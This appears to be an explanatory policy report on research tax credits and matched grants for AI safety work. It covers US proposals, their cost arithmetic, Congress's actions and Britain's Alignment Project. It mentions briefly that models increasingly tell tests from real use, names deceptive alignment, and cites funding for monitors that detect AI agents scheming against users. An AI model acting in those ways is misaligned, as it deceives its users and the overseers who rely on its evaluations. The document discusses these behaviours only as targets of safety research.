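# Tax credits and matched subsidies for private AI safety research

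## How research tax credits and matched grants work

A research tax credit lets a firm subtract part of its research spending from the tax it owes. The United States has had one since 1981, with a few lapses, and many other countries offer similar credits. A matched grant is public money for an approved research project, paid on condition that the recipient or another funder covers a stated share of the cost.

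Since 2025 some American lawyers and advocates have proposed using these tools to subsidize AI safety research, which aims to make AI systems less likely to cause harm. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation called for a 25 percent credit in *AI Security Tax Incentive* (2025). The law professors Mirit Eyal-Cohen and Yonathan Arbel made a longer academic case for a credit in *Racing to Safety* (2026). No country appears to have enacted a credit for AI safety research, so most of the evidence on how one would work comes from older subsidies for research in general and for drugs.

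### Why governments pay for private research

The usual argument for subsidizing private research is that the firm doing it receives only part of the benefit. Suppose a project costs $100 and would bring the firm $90, while customers and competitors who learn from it would gain another $150. The firm would lose $10, so it turns the project down, and society forgoes $240 of benefit that it could have had for $100. Economists call the $150 a spillover, meaning a benefit of one party's research that others receive without paying for it. A subsidy of slightly more than $10 would make the project profitable for the firm.

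Spillovers from research look large on average. The Congressional Research Service, in *The Federal Research and Development (R&D) Tax Credit* (2026), reports that estimates typically put the return to society at two to four times the return to the firm, with one estimate at twenty times. It calculates that the US credit would need an effective rate of 14 percent to bring private and social returns into line if the ratio is two, and 21 percent if it is four. It puts the current effective rate at 8.2 percent. It warns that social returns are hard to measure, so both target rates are rough.

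Research can also have negative spillovers. When rivals race to make the same discovery first, society can end up investing too much in research. Economists have generally found that positive spillovers outweigh this effect on average across the economy. That average may not hold for research that makes AI systems more capable, at least in frontier AI, where the race is unusually easy to see.

A general credit also doesn't steer firms toward particular kinds of research. Firms pick the projects with the highest private return, and the credit makes all of them cheaper. Jake Taylor noted in the Belfer Center's *Supporting a Public Purpose in Research & Development* (2021) that work on sharper ad targeting and on promoting controversial posts in social media feeds qualifies for the US credit. An AI company likewise gets help with both capability and safety research, so their relative cost barely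 changes. That is the reason to consider a larger credit for one category. The US already has one for drugs that treat rare conditions, called the orphan drug credit, though the Congressional Research Service sees little evidence to guide the choice of which categories to favor.

### What safety research is, and who gains from it

Alignment research is work on making AI systems do what people want. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model toward the ones they prefer.

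Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a model, which is hard because developers train models rather than writing their inner workings by hand. Some trace small groups of connected units in a neural network and try to establish what each group computes.

Evaluation research builds tests of what a model can and will do, such as whether it could give a novice meaningful help in making a biological weapon. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out such help. The report also found that reliable testing before release has become harder because models more often distinguish a test from real use.

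Much of this work produces knowledge that is expensive to find and cheap to copy. Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, compares it to the three-point seat belt, which Volvo opened to its competitors in 1959 and which, by Volvo's count, has saved over a million lives. A lab that publishes a breakthrough in interpretability cannot stop rivals from using it, and their customers are safer for it. (The seat belt is a slightly awkward example for his purpose, since on his own telling Volvo's bet paid off and helped to make its name. Some of the benefit did come back.)

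*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) adds that whoever explores an approach first pays the whole fixed cost before anyone knows whether it works. Trout expects this to hold back exploratory research most. By contrast, firms have spent their own money refining human-feedback training extensively because it improves their products.

Safety research also benefits the public by reducing the risk of accidents, apart from any gains from copying. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel argue that AI companies collect the rewards of powerful systems while society bears the gravest risks. Suppose, for illustration, that $10 million of research would cut the chance of a trillion-dollar accident by 0.01 percentage points. The research would be worth $100 million to society, but a company with only $50 billion to lose would save $5 million in expectation, so it would not do the research. Trout, who works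 for a company that insures AI risks, doubts that limited assets are the main problem, since the largest developers could absorb a $20 billion liability. He puts more weight on the race for market share and on spillovers.

Companies still have commercial reasons to work on some safety problems. Customers notice when a chatbot makes things up, and Trout expects competition to fund work on that and on other frequent, visible failures. Companies have less reason to prevent rare catastrophes, because a firm that makes them less likely has little to show customers for it. If Trout is right, a subsidy for all work labeled as safety would go partly to work that the market already funds.

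### What each instrument gives a firm that spends $100

Take a company that spends $100 on research and pays tax on its profits at 21 percent, the US federal corporate rate.

A deduction reduces the income on which a company pays tax, so deducting the $100 saves $21. Firms also deduct ordinary wages, so this is not in itself a special benefit for research. The argument over research has been about timing. From 2022, US firms had to spread the deduction over five years. Congress then restored the immediate deduction for domestic research, for tax years beginning after 31 December 2024, as the law firm Morgan Lewis explained in *New Section 174A Restores Domestic R&E Deductibility* (2025). The tax scholar Doron Narotzki, reviewing an earlier draft of Eyal-Cohen and Arbel's article on AI, listed faster expensing (an earlier deduction) among its measures, but that would now add little for domestic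 research.

A tax credit reduces the tax bill directly, so a $25 credit saves $25. An exemption reduces taxable income, so exempting $25 saves $5.25 at a 21 percent tax rate.

Tax credits are easy to confuse with tax exemptions. Haykel's *AI Security Tax Incentives* mixes them up when explaining the 25 percent credit that Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed. In its example, a developer has $1 billion of income and spends $40 million on qualifying research, and 25 percent of that spending, or $10 million, is treated as income exempt from tax. At a 21 percent tax rate, the exemption is worth $2.1 million, while a 25 percent credit would be worth $10 million. The group's memo describes a credit, so it presumably wants the larger sum, but a legislator who drafted from Haykel's example would enact a subsidy of about 5 percent of research spending.

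Research spending usually qualifies for both a credit and a deduction, and most legislatures would not want to pay for the same dollar twice. A US firm that claims the general research credit must therefore either reduce its deduction by the amount of the credit or take a smaller credit. The two options are worth the same to a corporation. With a 25 percent credit, a company that spends $100 on research can deduct $75, which saves $15.75 at the 21 percent corporate tax rate, and take the $25 credit. The research then costs it $59.25. Its user cost, meaning what one more dollar of research costs a firm after tax and subsidy, is about 59 cents.

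An ordinary tax credit reduces the tax a company owes, so a firm that makes a loss gets nothing from it that year, though it can often save the credit for later. A refundable credit pays the firm in cash when it owes too little tax to use the credit.

A matched grant does not depend on the company's tax position. With a one-for-one match on a $100 project, the government and the company each pay $50, and the company can deduct its share.

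| Instrument | Worth to the firm | Cost to the firm of $100 of research |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction only | $21.00 | $79.00 |
| Deduction, plus exemption of $25 of income | $26.25 | $73.75 |
| Deduction, plus 25% credit | $46.00 | $54.00 |
| The same, with the deduction reduced by the credit | $40.75 | $59.25 |
| 25% ordinary credit, firm owes no tax | $0 this year | $100.00 this year |
| 25% refundable credit, firm owes no tax | $25.00 this year | $75.00 this year |
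| One-for-one matched grant, firm deducts its own half | $60.50 | $39.50 |

The grant is far more generous here only because one for one is a high matching rate; a government could instead match one dollar for every three. Whatever the rate, credits and grants differ in who chooses the research. A company claiming a credit chooses its own projects and reports them afterwards on a tax return, whereas an agency must approve a grant project in advance. Taylor describes a sliding scale of government oversight, with self-reported credits at one end and direct grants at the other.

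### Research that would have happened anyway

Suppose a company would spend $40 million on safety research this year without a subsidy. The government introduces a 25 percent volume-based credit, which pays on all of the year's qualified expenses (the spending that the rules allow a firm to claim). The company raises its spending to $50 million, and the government pays $12.5 million. The credit causes $10 million of extra research, which economists call its additionality. The $10 million paid on the first $40 million of spending is a windfall, a subsidy for research the firm would have done anyway.

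Now suppose the company responds less and spends only $43 million. The state pays $10.75 million for $3 million of new research. The windfall is still $10 million, but the public cost of each new dollar of research rises from $1.25 to almost $3.60.

A windfall is a transfer from taxpayers to shareholders. The transfer itself wastes nothing, but the government has to raise the money through other taxes and could have used it elsewhere. Whether $3.60 is too much to pay for a dollar of new safety research depends on the spillovers. Both prices are good if that dollar brings society ten dollars of benefit, but only the lower one is if it brings two.

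In a third case, the company still spends $40 million on safety research but reports $50 million by counting $10 million of routine product testing as safety research. This is relabeling, which means reporting existing or ordinary spending as subsidized research without doing more of it. The state pays $12.5 million and gets no additional research, and the tax return shows the same figures as in the first case.

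An incremental credit pays only on spending above a base amount. Setting that base at exactly $40 million would remove the windfall here, but the government cannot observe what a firm would have spent without the credit. Grants have the same problem. If an agency pays $5 million toward a $10 million project that the company had already scheduled, the whole $5 million is windfall, although an official who reads the application in advance can at least ask whether the project would go ahead without the grant.

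### How a safety credit would sit on top of existing credits

American AI companies can already claim the general research credit in section 41 of the US tax code. The regular version pays 20 percent of qualified expenses above a base amount, and a simplified version, which firms use more, pays 14 percent. The rules for the base bring the effective average down to the 8.2 percent mentioned above. To qualify, research must be technological and experimental and aim at a new or improved product or process, including a more reliable one. Training a commercial model to refuse dangerous requests, or looking for attacks that break it before it is released, seems to fit. Researchers' wages and rented computer time both count as qualified expenses.

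Some safety work probably doesn't qualify for the general research credit. Section 41 excludes social science research and research on products already in commercial production, which could rule out studies of AI governance and some testing of released models. For much of the remaining safety work, a dedicated credit would add to the general one. Americans for Responsible Innovation describes its credit as a complement to existing research incentives. Taylor, writing before the AI proposals, also wanted to keep the general credit and add another for research with a public purpose.

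How much the top-up adds depends on how the law is written. If a company could claim both credits on the same dollar, a 25 percent safety credit and an effective 8.2 percent general credit would total 33.2 percent, and $100 of safety research would cost about $53 after the adjustment to the deduction. If the company had to choose, the safety credit would replace the general one and add about 17 percentage points. The memo from Americans for Responsible Innovation does not specify whether companies could claim both.

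The choice also affects the simplified credit, which is 14 percent of a firm's research spending above a base equal to half its average over the previous three years. Consider a company that spends $1 billion a year on qualified research, $100 million of it on safety. Its simplified credit is 14 percent of $500 million, or $70 million. If it moves the safety spending to a new 25 percent credit while its past safety spending stays in the base, it gains $25 million from the new credit, but its simplified credit falls to 14 percent of $400 million, or $56 million. The net gain is $11 million, or 11 percent of its safety spending. If Congress also took past safety spending out of the base, the simplified credit would fall by only $7 million, and the net gain would be 18 percent.

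Section 41 excludes research that another party pays for, so the government's half of a matched project should earn no general credit. Taylor complained that companies had nonetheless found ways to claim credits on costs that government contracts paid for.

A safety credit that copied the terms of section 41 would have the same limits for unprofitable firms. The section 41 credit is not refundable. It can offset only about three quarters of a large company's income tax, and the company can carry unused credit back one year or forward up to twenty. Young firms with receipts of $5 million or less may use up to $500,000 of the credit a year against payroll tax, but companies with billions in revenue do not qualify. Trout described several leading AI start-ups in 2025 as running enormous losses, and such companies might not be able to use the credit for years. Haykel suggests in a footnote that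 the credit could be refundable, transferable or tradeable for developers operating at a loss.

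## The case for a dedicated tax credit

In March 2025, Americans for Responsible Innovation wanted a safety tax credit in the large budget bill that Republicans in Congress were preparing. Axios reported that month that the group was starting to lobby Republicans, who had almost no interest in new rules for the AI industry and might accept an incentive more easily. The Republicans planned to use reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass tax and spending measures with a simple majority instead of the 60 votes most bills need. A tax credit fits that procedure, but a rule telling companies how to test their models probably doesn't because it barely affects the budget.

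The group built its case on two episodes at OpenAI. In 2023 the company promised a fifth of its computing power to a new "superalignment" team, which would study severe risks from AI. Less than a year later it disbanded the team, and both team leaders resigned. One, Jan Leike, wrote that his researchers had at times struggled to get computing power. In 2024 OpenAI reportedly rushed the safety evaluations of its model GPT-4o to stay ahead of competitors, and its own analysis after the launch showed that the model exceeded the company's limit for harmful persuasion.

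Haykel adds an argument from national security. Many American officials and developers want a coalition of democracies to stay ahead of authoritarian rivals in AI. He grants that this may be necessary, but thinks it gives companies another reason to put capability first at a time when more powerful systems are making safety research more important to national security.

### The terms of the 2025 proposal

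Haykel describes a 25 percent credit for developers of frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems. Universities and independent testing organizations could not claim it themselves. In his example of a developer with $40 million of qualifying research, he confuses a credit with an exemption, but the group's own memo does not contain this error.

The developer must also have spent more on qualifying research than in the previous year. Haykel says this makes the credit reward new research, but in his example the credit is 25 percent of the whole $40 million, so a company that spent only slightly more than the year before would receive the full credit.

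The research must fall into one of eight areas:

- governance, such as frameworks for oversight and risk management
- security against attacks and unauthorized access
- safety, which here means robustness and fail-safe mechanisms
- bias and fairness
- alignment
- transparency, including interpretability
- data privacy
- collaboration between people and AI systems

Haykel rightly calls this approach expansive. Companies already need privacy work to satisfy customers and regulators, and research on human-AI collaboration could include ordinary studies of how people use a chatbot. A company could therefore increase its claim every year without doing any more work on catastrophic risks. The list also doesn't name tests for dangerous capabilities, although a rushed evaluation is one of the group's two main examples. Such tests might count as risk management.

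Claimants would have to publish their findings, with redactions where publication would harm security. Haykel wants this so that other developers can use the results and outsiders can judge whether the credit is producing meaningful research. The condition might also discourage claims for commercially valuable projects. Suppose publishing the results of a $100 project would cost a company $30 in profit. The company would not claim a $25 credit for that project. It would fund most projects with that much commercial value anyway, and capability work passed off as safety work would often be among them. The effect of the condition depends largely on how freely companies could redact, which the group leaves to the officials who would write the rules.

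Each claimant would also need a public safety framework. The group's memo calls it a Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's name for its own framework, and requires it to cover areas including risk assessment, security, bias, incident response and human oversight. Haykel adds "if-then" statements about what the developer would do if a model crossed a dangerous capability threshold. He notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already had such frameworks, so the condition would have required little extra work from the most likely claimants. To qualify, a developer would have to maintain and update its framework, but the credit would not depend on whether it followed the framework.

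The Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service would run the credit. They could consult the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the Federal Trade Commission, but would not have to. The credit would expire after ten years. The group thinks this is long enough for companies to plan around, and that the expiry would prompt Congress to review the results. The group did not estimate the total cost or propose a limit on how much one company could claim.

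*Tax incentives for AI safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes letting companies deduct an extra 50 percent of costs such as safety researchers' salaries. At the 21 percent corporate rate, that is worth 10.5 cents per dollar spent, less than half of what a 25 percent credit pays. The tax scholar Reuven Avi-Yonah (2025), in *Can Tax Policy Help Us Control Artificial Intelligence*, proposed tax incentives aimed at hallucinations and other problems with AI. Hallucinations are a questionable target if Trout is right that competition already pushes companies to fix the failures that customers notice.

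### Eyal-Cohen and Arbel's framework

Eyal-Cohen and Arbel propose a research credit as one of three tax measures, alongside a credit for people who buy safe AI products and a way to take tax benefits back from unsafe developers. They argue that AI labs spend tens to hundreds of times more on making systems powerful than on making them safe. The columnist Parmy Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, found a similar imbalance in rough staffing estimates and suggested that the people working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight. These ratios don't show how much safety research would be enough, since training a large model is expensive and studying one may not be, but they suggest that a modest subsidy would be large relative to current safety budgets.

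Arbel argues that a subsidy can influence AI companies even though they have plenty of money, just as the orphan drug credit drew wealthy drug companies into work on rare diseases. He says the subsidy matters when a research director decides where to send the next team of engineers or cluster of chips. He also uses the superalignment team as an example, saying that OpenAI promised it 20 percent of a computing power base but gave it 1 to 2 percent of that base.

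Whether a credit would have saved that team depends on how scarce the chips were. If a company can easily rent more chips, a 25 percent credit lowers the cost of safety computing, and the team may well get more hours. But if the company has a fixed number of chips, and an hour that costs $2 is worth $5 to a product team, the credit returns only 50 cents, so the safety team gets the hour only if its work is worth at least $4.50 to the company. Leike's complaint suggests that OpenAI was closer to the second situation, in which a credit on the rental price does much less.

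The article grew out of a 2025 draft, *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future*, by Eyal-Cohen (signing as Eyal) and Arbel. Narotzki, who reviewed the draft, reports that its subsidies would cover alignment research, interpretability, tests of how systems withstand attack, and training staff to design secure systems. Such training is not research, so in that respect the draft was broader than the proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel conceded that nobody can yet measure safety investment precisely. They wanted to start with broad categories of spending that officials could verify and refine them later, because waiting for perfect measures would leave capability research with its advantage.

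A dedicated credit invites "safety-washing", in which a company presents ordinary or cosmetic work as safety work. To prevent this, *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* (2025) proposed requiring detailed documentation, comparing claims with emerging industry benchmarks and drawing on the IRS's experience of judging ordinary research claims. Arbel says that the final article adds attestation and audits. He also doubts that companies would cheat. He argues that they already have strong reasons to spend on capability research, so an elaborate scheme to divert a modest safety subsidy toward it would be irrational, especially given the damage to their reputations.

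That reply addresses one kind of abuse, in which a company takes the subsidy to do more capability research. But a company could also relabel routine testing as safety research without any elaborate scheme. Audits would have to catch this, and Arbel's point about saturated incentives doesn't make that easier.

Narotzki calls the framework a pragmatic alternative to rigid regulation, but he lists several difficulties that the paper acknowledges. There are no widely accepted metrics for telling genuine efforts from superficial ones. The IRS may lack the expertise to evaluate claims about AI and could need retraining or outside help. Companies may lobby for weaker standards or move to other countries to escape penalties.

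#### Credits for buyers

Arbel suggests a tax credit for businesses and individuals that use certified AI services. It might be 10 percent on each token, the small unit of text by which AI companies bill customers. Certification would cover properties that the market may not fully reward, such as robustness to malicious inputs, safeguards against misuse, reasoning that people can interpret, and resistance to deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training while pursuing other goals. He would begin with common-sense requirements and update them once or twice a year.

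The main attraction of a buyers' credit is that it reaches foreign companies, which a US research credit mostly can't. Arbel points to American tax breaks for energy-efficient products. Korean appliance makers and Japanese carmakers redesigned their products to qualify, with no treaty needed. A buyers' credit also pays for a property of the finished product, so a company gains nothing by reclassifying items in its research budget.

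Certifying AI is harder than certifying a refrigerator, though, because nobody has a test for deceptive alignment comparable to measuring electricity use. Models that can tell a test from real use make such a test harder to build. The buyers' credit could also cost far more than the research credit. If customers bought $10 billion of certified services in a year, a 10 percent credit would cost $1 billion, against $10 million for the research credit in Haykel's example. If every leading model earned the certificate, the credit would do little to favor the safest, because buyers would get the discount whichever one they chose.

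#### Taking benefits back

The 2025 draft proposed escalating penalties for developers that failed to meet safety standards. According to Narotzki, these included a tax surcharge on companies whose systems caused foreseeable harm to the public or to critical infrastructure. Companies would also have had to repay tax benefits if their systems later failed seriously. The revenue would have paid for independent safety research and better benchmarks. In their 2026 article, Eyal-Cohen and Arbel emphasize recapturing tax benefits from unsafe developers and spending the money on public safety initiatives.

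Recapture is a much milder penalty than a surcharge. A company that has received $10 million a year for five years can lose at most $50 million through recapture, even if its system has done $1 billion of damage. A company that never claimed the credit has nothing to repay, so the most reckless developers could avoid the penalty by not applying. Recapture would also provide money for public research only after something had gone wrong.

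Arbel accepts that tax credits don't fully solve the spillover problem. He would add patents on safety techniques, which holders would have to license to everyone at modest royalties, and would have governments give purchasing priority to companies that lead on safety.

### Why a credit might pass where rules would not

According to Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, American policymakers fear falling behind China if they regulate AI and inviting a disaster if they don't. Rules that raise the cost of developing AI seem to handicap only American companies. A credit avoids this problem because it can make safety research profitable without making capability research unprofitable.

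Arbel thinks the argument for incentives gets stronger as the race intensifies, since incentives don't require any senator to defend restricting an American company. He does not present credits as a permanent substitute for rules, and has also argued for taxing AI and giving the government the power to pause it, according to AI Frontiers' *Yonathan Arbel*. He expects credits to improve later rules, because researchers now know too little about making models safe to write good standards, and subsidized work could supply those standards. Courts could also treat practices that became common as evidence of reasonable care in negligence cases.

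He also hopes a credit would change company culture. Every American lab has people who care about safety, and a credit would give them more influence. His examples are Volvo, which adopted the three-point seat belt nine years before federal law required seat belts in new cars, and the nuclear industry, which set up its own safety body after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. Both show that companies can act on safety before the law requires it, but they are weak evidence for a subsidy because neither involved one. Volvo wanted a commercial advantage, and the nuclear industry was reacting to a frightening accident.

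The case for these measures is ultimately that they are cheap, politically feasible and compatible with any later regulation, so adopting them has a higher expected value than doing nothing. This holds if the credit stays small and funds some research that would not otherwise happen. If much of the money goes to research that companies would have done anyway, the credit is no longer cheap.

### What Congress did

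The budget bill did not include the credit that Americans for Responsible Innovation sought. The House version of May 2025 restored the immediate deduction for domestic research for five years (Skinner and Liskov, *House Reconciliation Bill Would Restore Expensing for Domestic R&D Prospectively*, 2025). The final act made that deduction permanent, with no preference for safety research. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the bill's most prominent AI provision, a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026).

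No member of Congress appears to have introduced a credit for AI safety research since then, though some have proposed AI tax credits for other purposes. The AI Workforce Training Act of February 2026 would pay 30 percent of the cost of teaching employees to use and build AI, up to $2,500 per person each year (FedScoop, *House bill seeks AI workforce tax credits, agency-led outreach*). An omnibus bill that Rep. Lieu's office (2026) drafted in April includes a credit for cybersecurity education.

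Other legislators would tax AI companies. Senator Bernie Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would put an excise tax on "systemically important AI activity". Representative Greg Casar proposed taxing AI companies' tokens or revenue, whichever raised more, to pay for jobs in construction and care (Nextgov, *Tech Bills of the Week*, August 2026).

OpenAI has asked for a broader version of the general research credit that would cover more rented computing. In *OpenAI's Call for Modernized R&D Credit Rule Makes Perfect Sense*, the law professor Andrew Leahey supports updating the rule but doesn't want research policy to become a subsidy machine for AI. Broadening the general credit would work against a dedicated safety credit, because it would also make computing cheaper for capability research and so shrink the advantage that the dedicated credit gave to safety.

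The largest bipartisan effort relied mainly on rules and public spending. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix 2026) lists its four titles as frontier AI governance, workforce, cybersecurity, and research and international cooperation. The draft would require the largest developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks and undergo outside audits twice a year. It would also authorize $100 million a year for the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates AI systems, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The same $100 million would fund a 25 percent tax credit on $400 million of company research.

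The sponsors then split the draft into separate bills. In July, the House Science Committee approved the bills assigned to it, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, as Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. The safety rules went into the FRONTIER Act, which was assigned to a different committee. After Democrats won both houses in the November elections, Trahan began to rework that bill and might advance it without Obernolte, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

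In 2025 advocates could fairly say that binding rules were unavailable, but these events have weakened that premise. By November 2026 Anthropic had given members of Congress its own draft bill, which would require the largest developers to test models, publish safety plans and submit to outside review, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Rob Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks an AI safety bill could probably find 60 votes in the Senate. However, President Trump opposes binding AI regulation, and overriding his veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives. He might sign a tax credit, since it would bind nobody, but Congress would still have to give money to AI companies when, by Wiblin's figures, two thirds of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly.

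Binding rules would also change what a credit could buy. If the law required developers to test their models and hire auditors, a subsidy for testing would mostly pay for work they had to do anyway. A credit would make more sense for research that the law can't yet require because nobody knows what to prescribe. Arbel makes a similar point when he writes that AI does not yet have an equivalent of the three-point seat belt.

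## The case for matched grants

When nobody yet knows what safety rules should require, a government can fund the missing research through grants to individual projects. Its reviewers read each proposal before funding it, so they can choose work that companies would not do on their own, refuse work that would mainly make models more capable, and require recipients to share their findings.

Suppose, ignoring taxes, that a developer is considering three projects that cost $10 million each. Routine testing before a launch is worth $12 million to the company, so the company will do it without a subsidy. An interpretability project is worth $6 million to it, and theoretical work on alignment only $1 million. A 25 percent credit would pay $2.5 million toward the testing but would not change which projects the company does, because the interpretability project would still cost it $7.5 million. A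 50 percent credit would get the interpretability project done, but the government would pay $5 million for it and another $5 million for the testing. A one-for-one matched grant for interpretability alone would get the same project done for $5 million. The theoretical work would need a grant of more than $9 million.

The saving depends on the reviewers knowing which project the company would have done anyway. If they chose at random between the testing and the interpretability project, they would spend $5 million each time and get $10 million of new research half the time. On average, that is a dollar of public money per dollar of new research, the same as the 50 percent credit. Reviewers who do better than chance get more new research per dollar than the credit does. They may do worse than chance, though, because the company decides what to submit, and it gains $5 million from a grant for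 the testing but only $1 million from one for interpretability.

### What a match does to the price

If the government adds *m* dollars for each dollar the company spends, the company pays 1/(1 + *m*) of each dollar of research. The company therefore pays 50 cents per dollar of research under a one-for-one match, 75 cents if the government adds one dollar for every three private dollars, and 25 cents if it adds three dollars for every private dollar.

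A grant and a tax credit at the same rate give a profitable company the same price for research. At 25 percent, each lowers the price of a dollar of research to 75 cents before tax, and the two prices remain equal after US corporate tax if the company deducts only its own share of the spending. A company that owes no tax gets the lower price immediately only from the grant, unless the credit is refundable.

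A grant fund also has a fixed total. If a legislature puts $100 million into a one-for-one fund, the fund supports $200 million of research and can't cost the government more than $100 million. If the legislature instead budgets $100 million for a 25 percent credit, expecting companies to spend $400 million, and they claim $1 billion in spending, the credit costs $250 million. A legislature could cap the credit too, but it would then need a way to divide the money. Cutting every claim in proportion would leave companies unsure of the rate when they plan their research, and ranking claims by merit would turn the credit into a grant program.

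The drawback of the cap is that a match lowers a company's costs only within the approved budget. If a $10 million project goes unexpectedly well and the company wants to expand it, the company pays the full cost of the additional work. A volume-based credit would still cover part of it.

### The Alignment Project

The largest public example in AI safety is Britain's Alignment Project. The AI Security Institute, a research body inside the government's science department, launched the fund in July 2025 with a little over £15 million. By the time it named the first 60 winners in early 2026, the total had reached £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The winners came from eight countries, as Government Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join AI Alignment project* reported. Grants ran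 from £50,000 to £1 million, and averaged about £450,000 if the full £27 million went to the 60 projects.

Winners could also get computing power and regular advice from the institute's researchers. Amazon's cloud business offered up to £5 million in computing credits, according to CIFAR, the Canadian research organization through which Canada's AI safety institute contributed. Independent researchers who study large models often lack computing power, so the credits may matter as much as the cash for some projects.

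OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon joined governments and philanthropists in paying outside researchers, whereas a tax credit would send public money to companies. The fund covers all eligible costs, so recipients do not have to contribute a share. It is therefore a co-funded scheme rather than a matched grant in the strict sense.

OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* explains why the company might want to do this. OpenAI thinks companies like itself are best placed for work that needs the newest models and a great deal of computing. It sees no such advantage in much conceptual and theoretical work, and it wants outsiders to pursue ideas that would still matter if today's methods stop working as models improve. Like the third project in the example above, this research is worth little to any one company. OpenAI's explanation supports the claim that companies leave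 such work undone, though a company also benefits when outsiders share the work.

Company funding raises the question of who chooses the projects. OpenAI says that its contribution had no influence on selection and only increased the number of already vetted projects that the fund could support. At the average grant size, its £5.6 million would pay for about 12 projects. Other funders could have had more influence, because the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allowed each funder to score applications by its own criteria. A company that joined before the applications arrived could therefore favor research that makes its own approach look good, and a government copying the scheme would be wise to remove that option.

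#### Whether companies can apply

Companies may apply to the fund, but only some of its funders accept their applications, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). Non-profits and universities typically receive grants, while companies may instead receive venture capital, which a private investor provides in return for a share of the business. Such an investment isn't a subsidy if it is made on market terms.

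Under British subsidy law, an organization that sells goods or services may also be ineligible if it has received more than £315,000 under the relevant rules in the past three fiscal years. That is less than a third of the largest standard grant. A start-up working on interpretability tools could still benefit, but the scheme was not designed to fund research inside a frontier developer. It therefore offers little evidence on whether a government can influence such a company's own safety budget.

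#### How the fund chose

The institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101, and 60 of those won, about one in 13 of all applicants.

Reviewers asked whether a project was relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and whether the team was likely to deliver. Each shortlisted applicant then worked for several weeks with a "research sponsor" from the institute, who helped improve the proposal. The sponsors did not sit on the final panel, to avoid advocacy bias.

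Three of the winners show what this kind of selection can reach:

- LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, with the checker trained to have as little agency as possible.
- The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, with colleagues, are applying the theory of rules and incentives to the control of AI systems, including the question of what a system should be made to forget.
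- The physicists Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method whose outcomes follow a known probability distribution, which could make a model's behavior easier to predict.

The economists' project would be hard to fund through the section 41 tax credit, which excludes social science, and no developer has an obvious reason to pay for work on incentives that any rival could use.

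The third project shows the limits of expert screening. Silverstein and Ganguli will also examine whether a change to the attention blocks, a central part of modern language models, speeds up training and improves performance. If it does, it will also help capability research. The reviewers could read the whole plan before deciding, which a tax inspector could not, and they may have judged that the safety benefit was worth it. But the fund evidently had no rule against funding anything that raises capability, since such a rule would probably have excluded this project.

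#### Who gets the results

A grant agreement can make publication a condition of payment. The Alignment Project's standard terms are looser. Recipients own the intellectual property they create, and the fund gets a free worldwide license to use it and to license it to others. The UK AI Security Institute said it would probably decide publication requirements case by case, with separate expectations for projects backed by venture capital. If a recipient withholds a useful technique, the license protects the public only if the fund learns of the technique and uses its rights.

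The tax credit proposed by Americans for Responsible Innovation would also require publication, but a grant agency can enforce that condition more easily. The Alignment Project pays monthly in arrears after recipients report on their milestones, and funders can stop paying or ask for part of the money back if a project fails without good reason. A tax authority would usually discover a missing report only after the company had claimed its credit.

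#### The second round

The UK AI Security Institute promised to open a second round of *The Alignment Project* in the summer of 2026. By August, the project's page listed applications as closed and a similar program in 2026 as unlikely, without giving a reason. The institute still expected to run other grants for academics. The first round's projects were meant to last 6 to 24 months, so many will not have finished, and it is too early to judge the research.

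### Other schemes and their matching rules

Most other public grants for AI safety since 2025 have also required no matching funds from recipients. The UK AI Security Institute's Challenge Fund, launched in March 2025, offered £50,000 to £200,000 to universities and non-profits. An earlier program on the risks of AI in infrastructure such as energy grids and financial markets chose 20 projects. On its *Grants* page, the institute asked for research that "would not otherwise occur", a direct test of additionality.

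The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), another British public funder, runs the Scaling Trust program. The program, backed by nearly £50 million, pays for open-source tools and basic research that would let AI agents deal with one another securely. ARIA's *Scaling Trust call for proposals* set grants at £100,000 to £3 million, and according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *Scaling Trust* notice, applicants needed no match funding. By requiring open-source tools, ARIA settled in advance the question that the Alignment Project left to case-by-case decisions.

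Britain also announced an £11 million fund in September 2025 for new ways of checking AI systems, according to the OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026). The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, announced 11 grants worth more than $5 million in its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. One went to Apollo Research, a safety organization, for monitors that detect AI agents scheming against their users.

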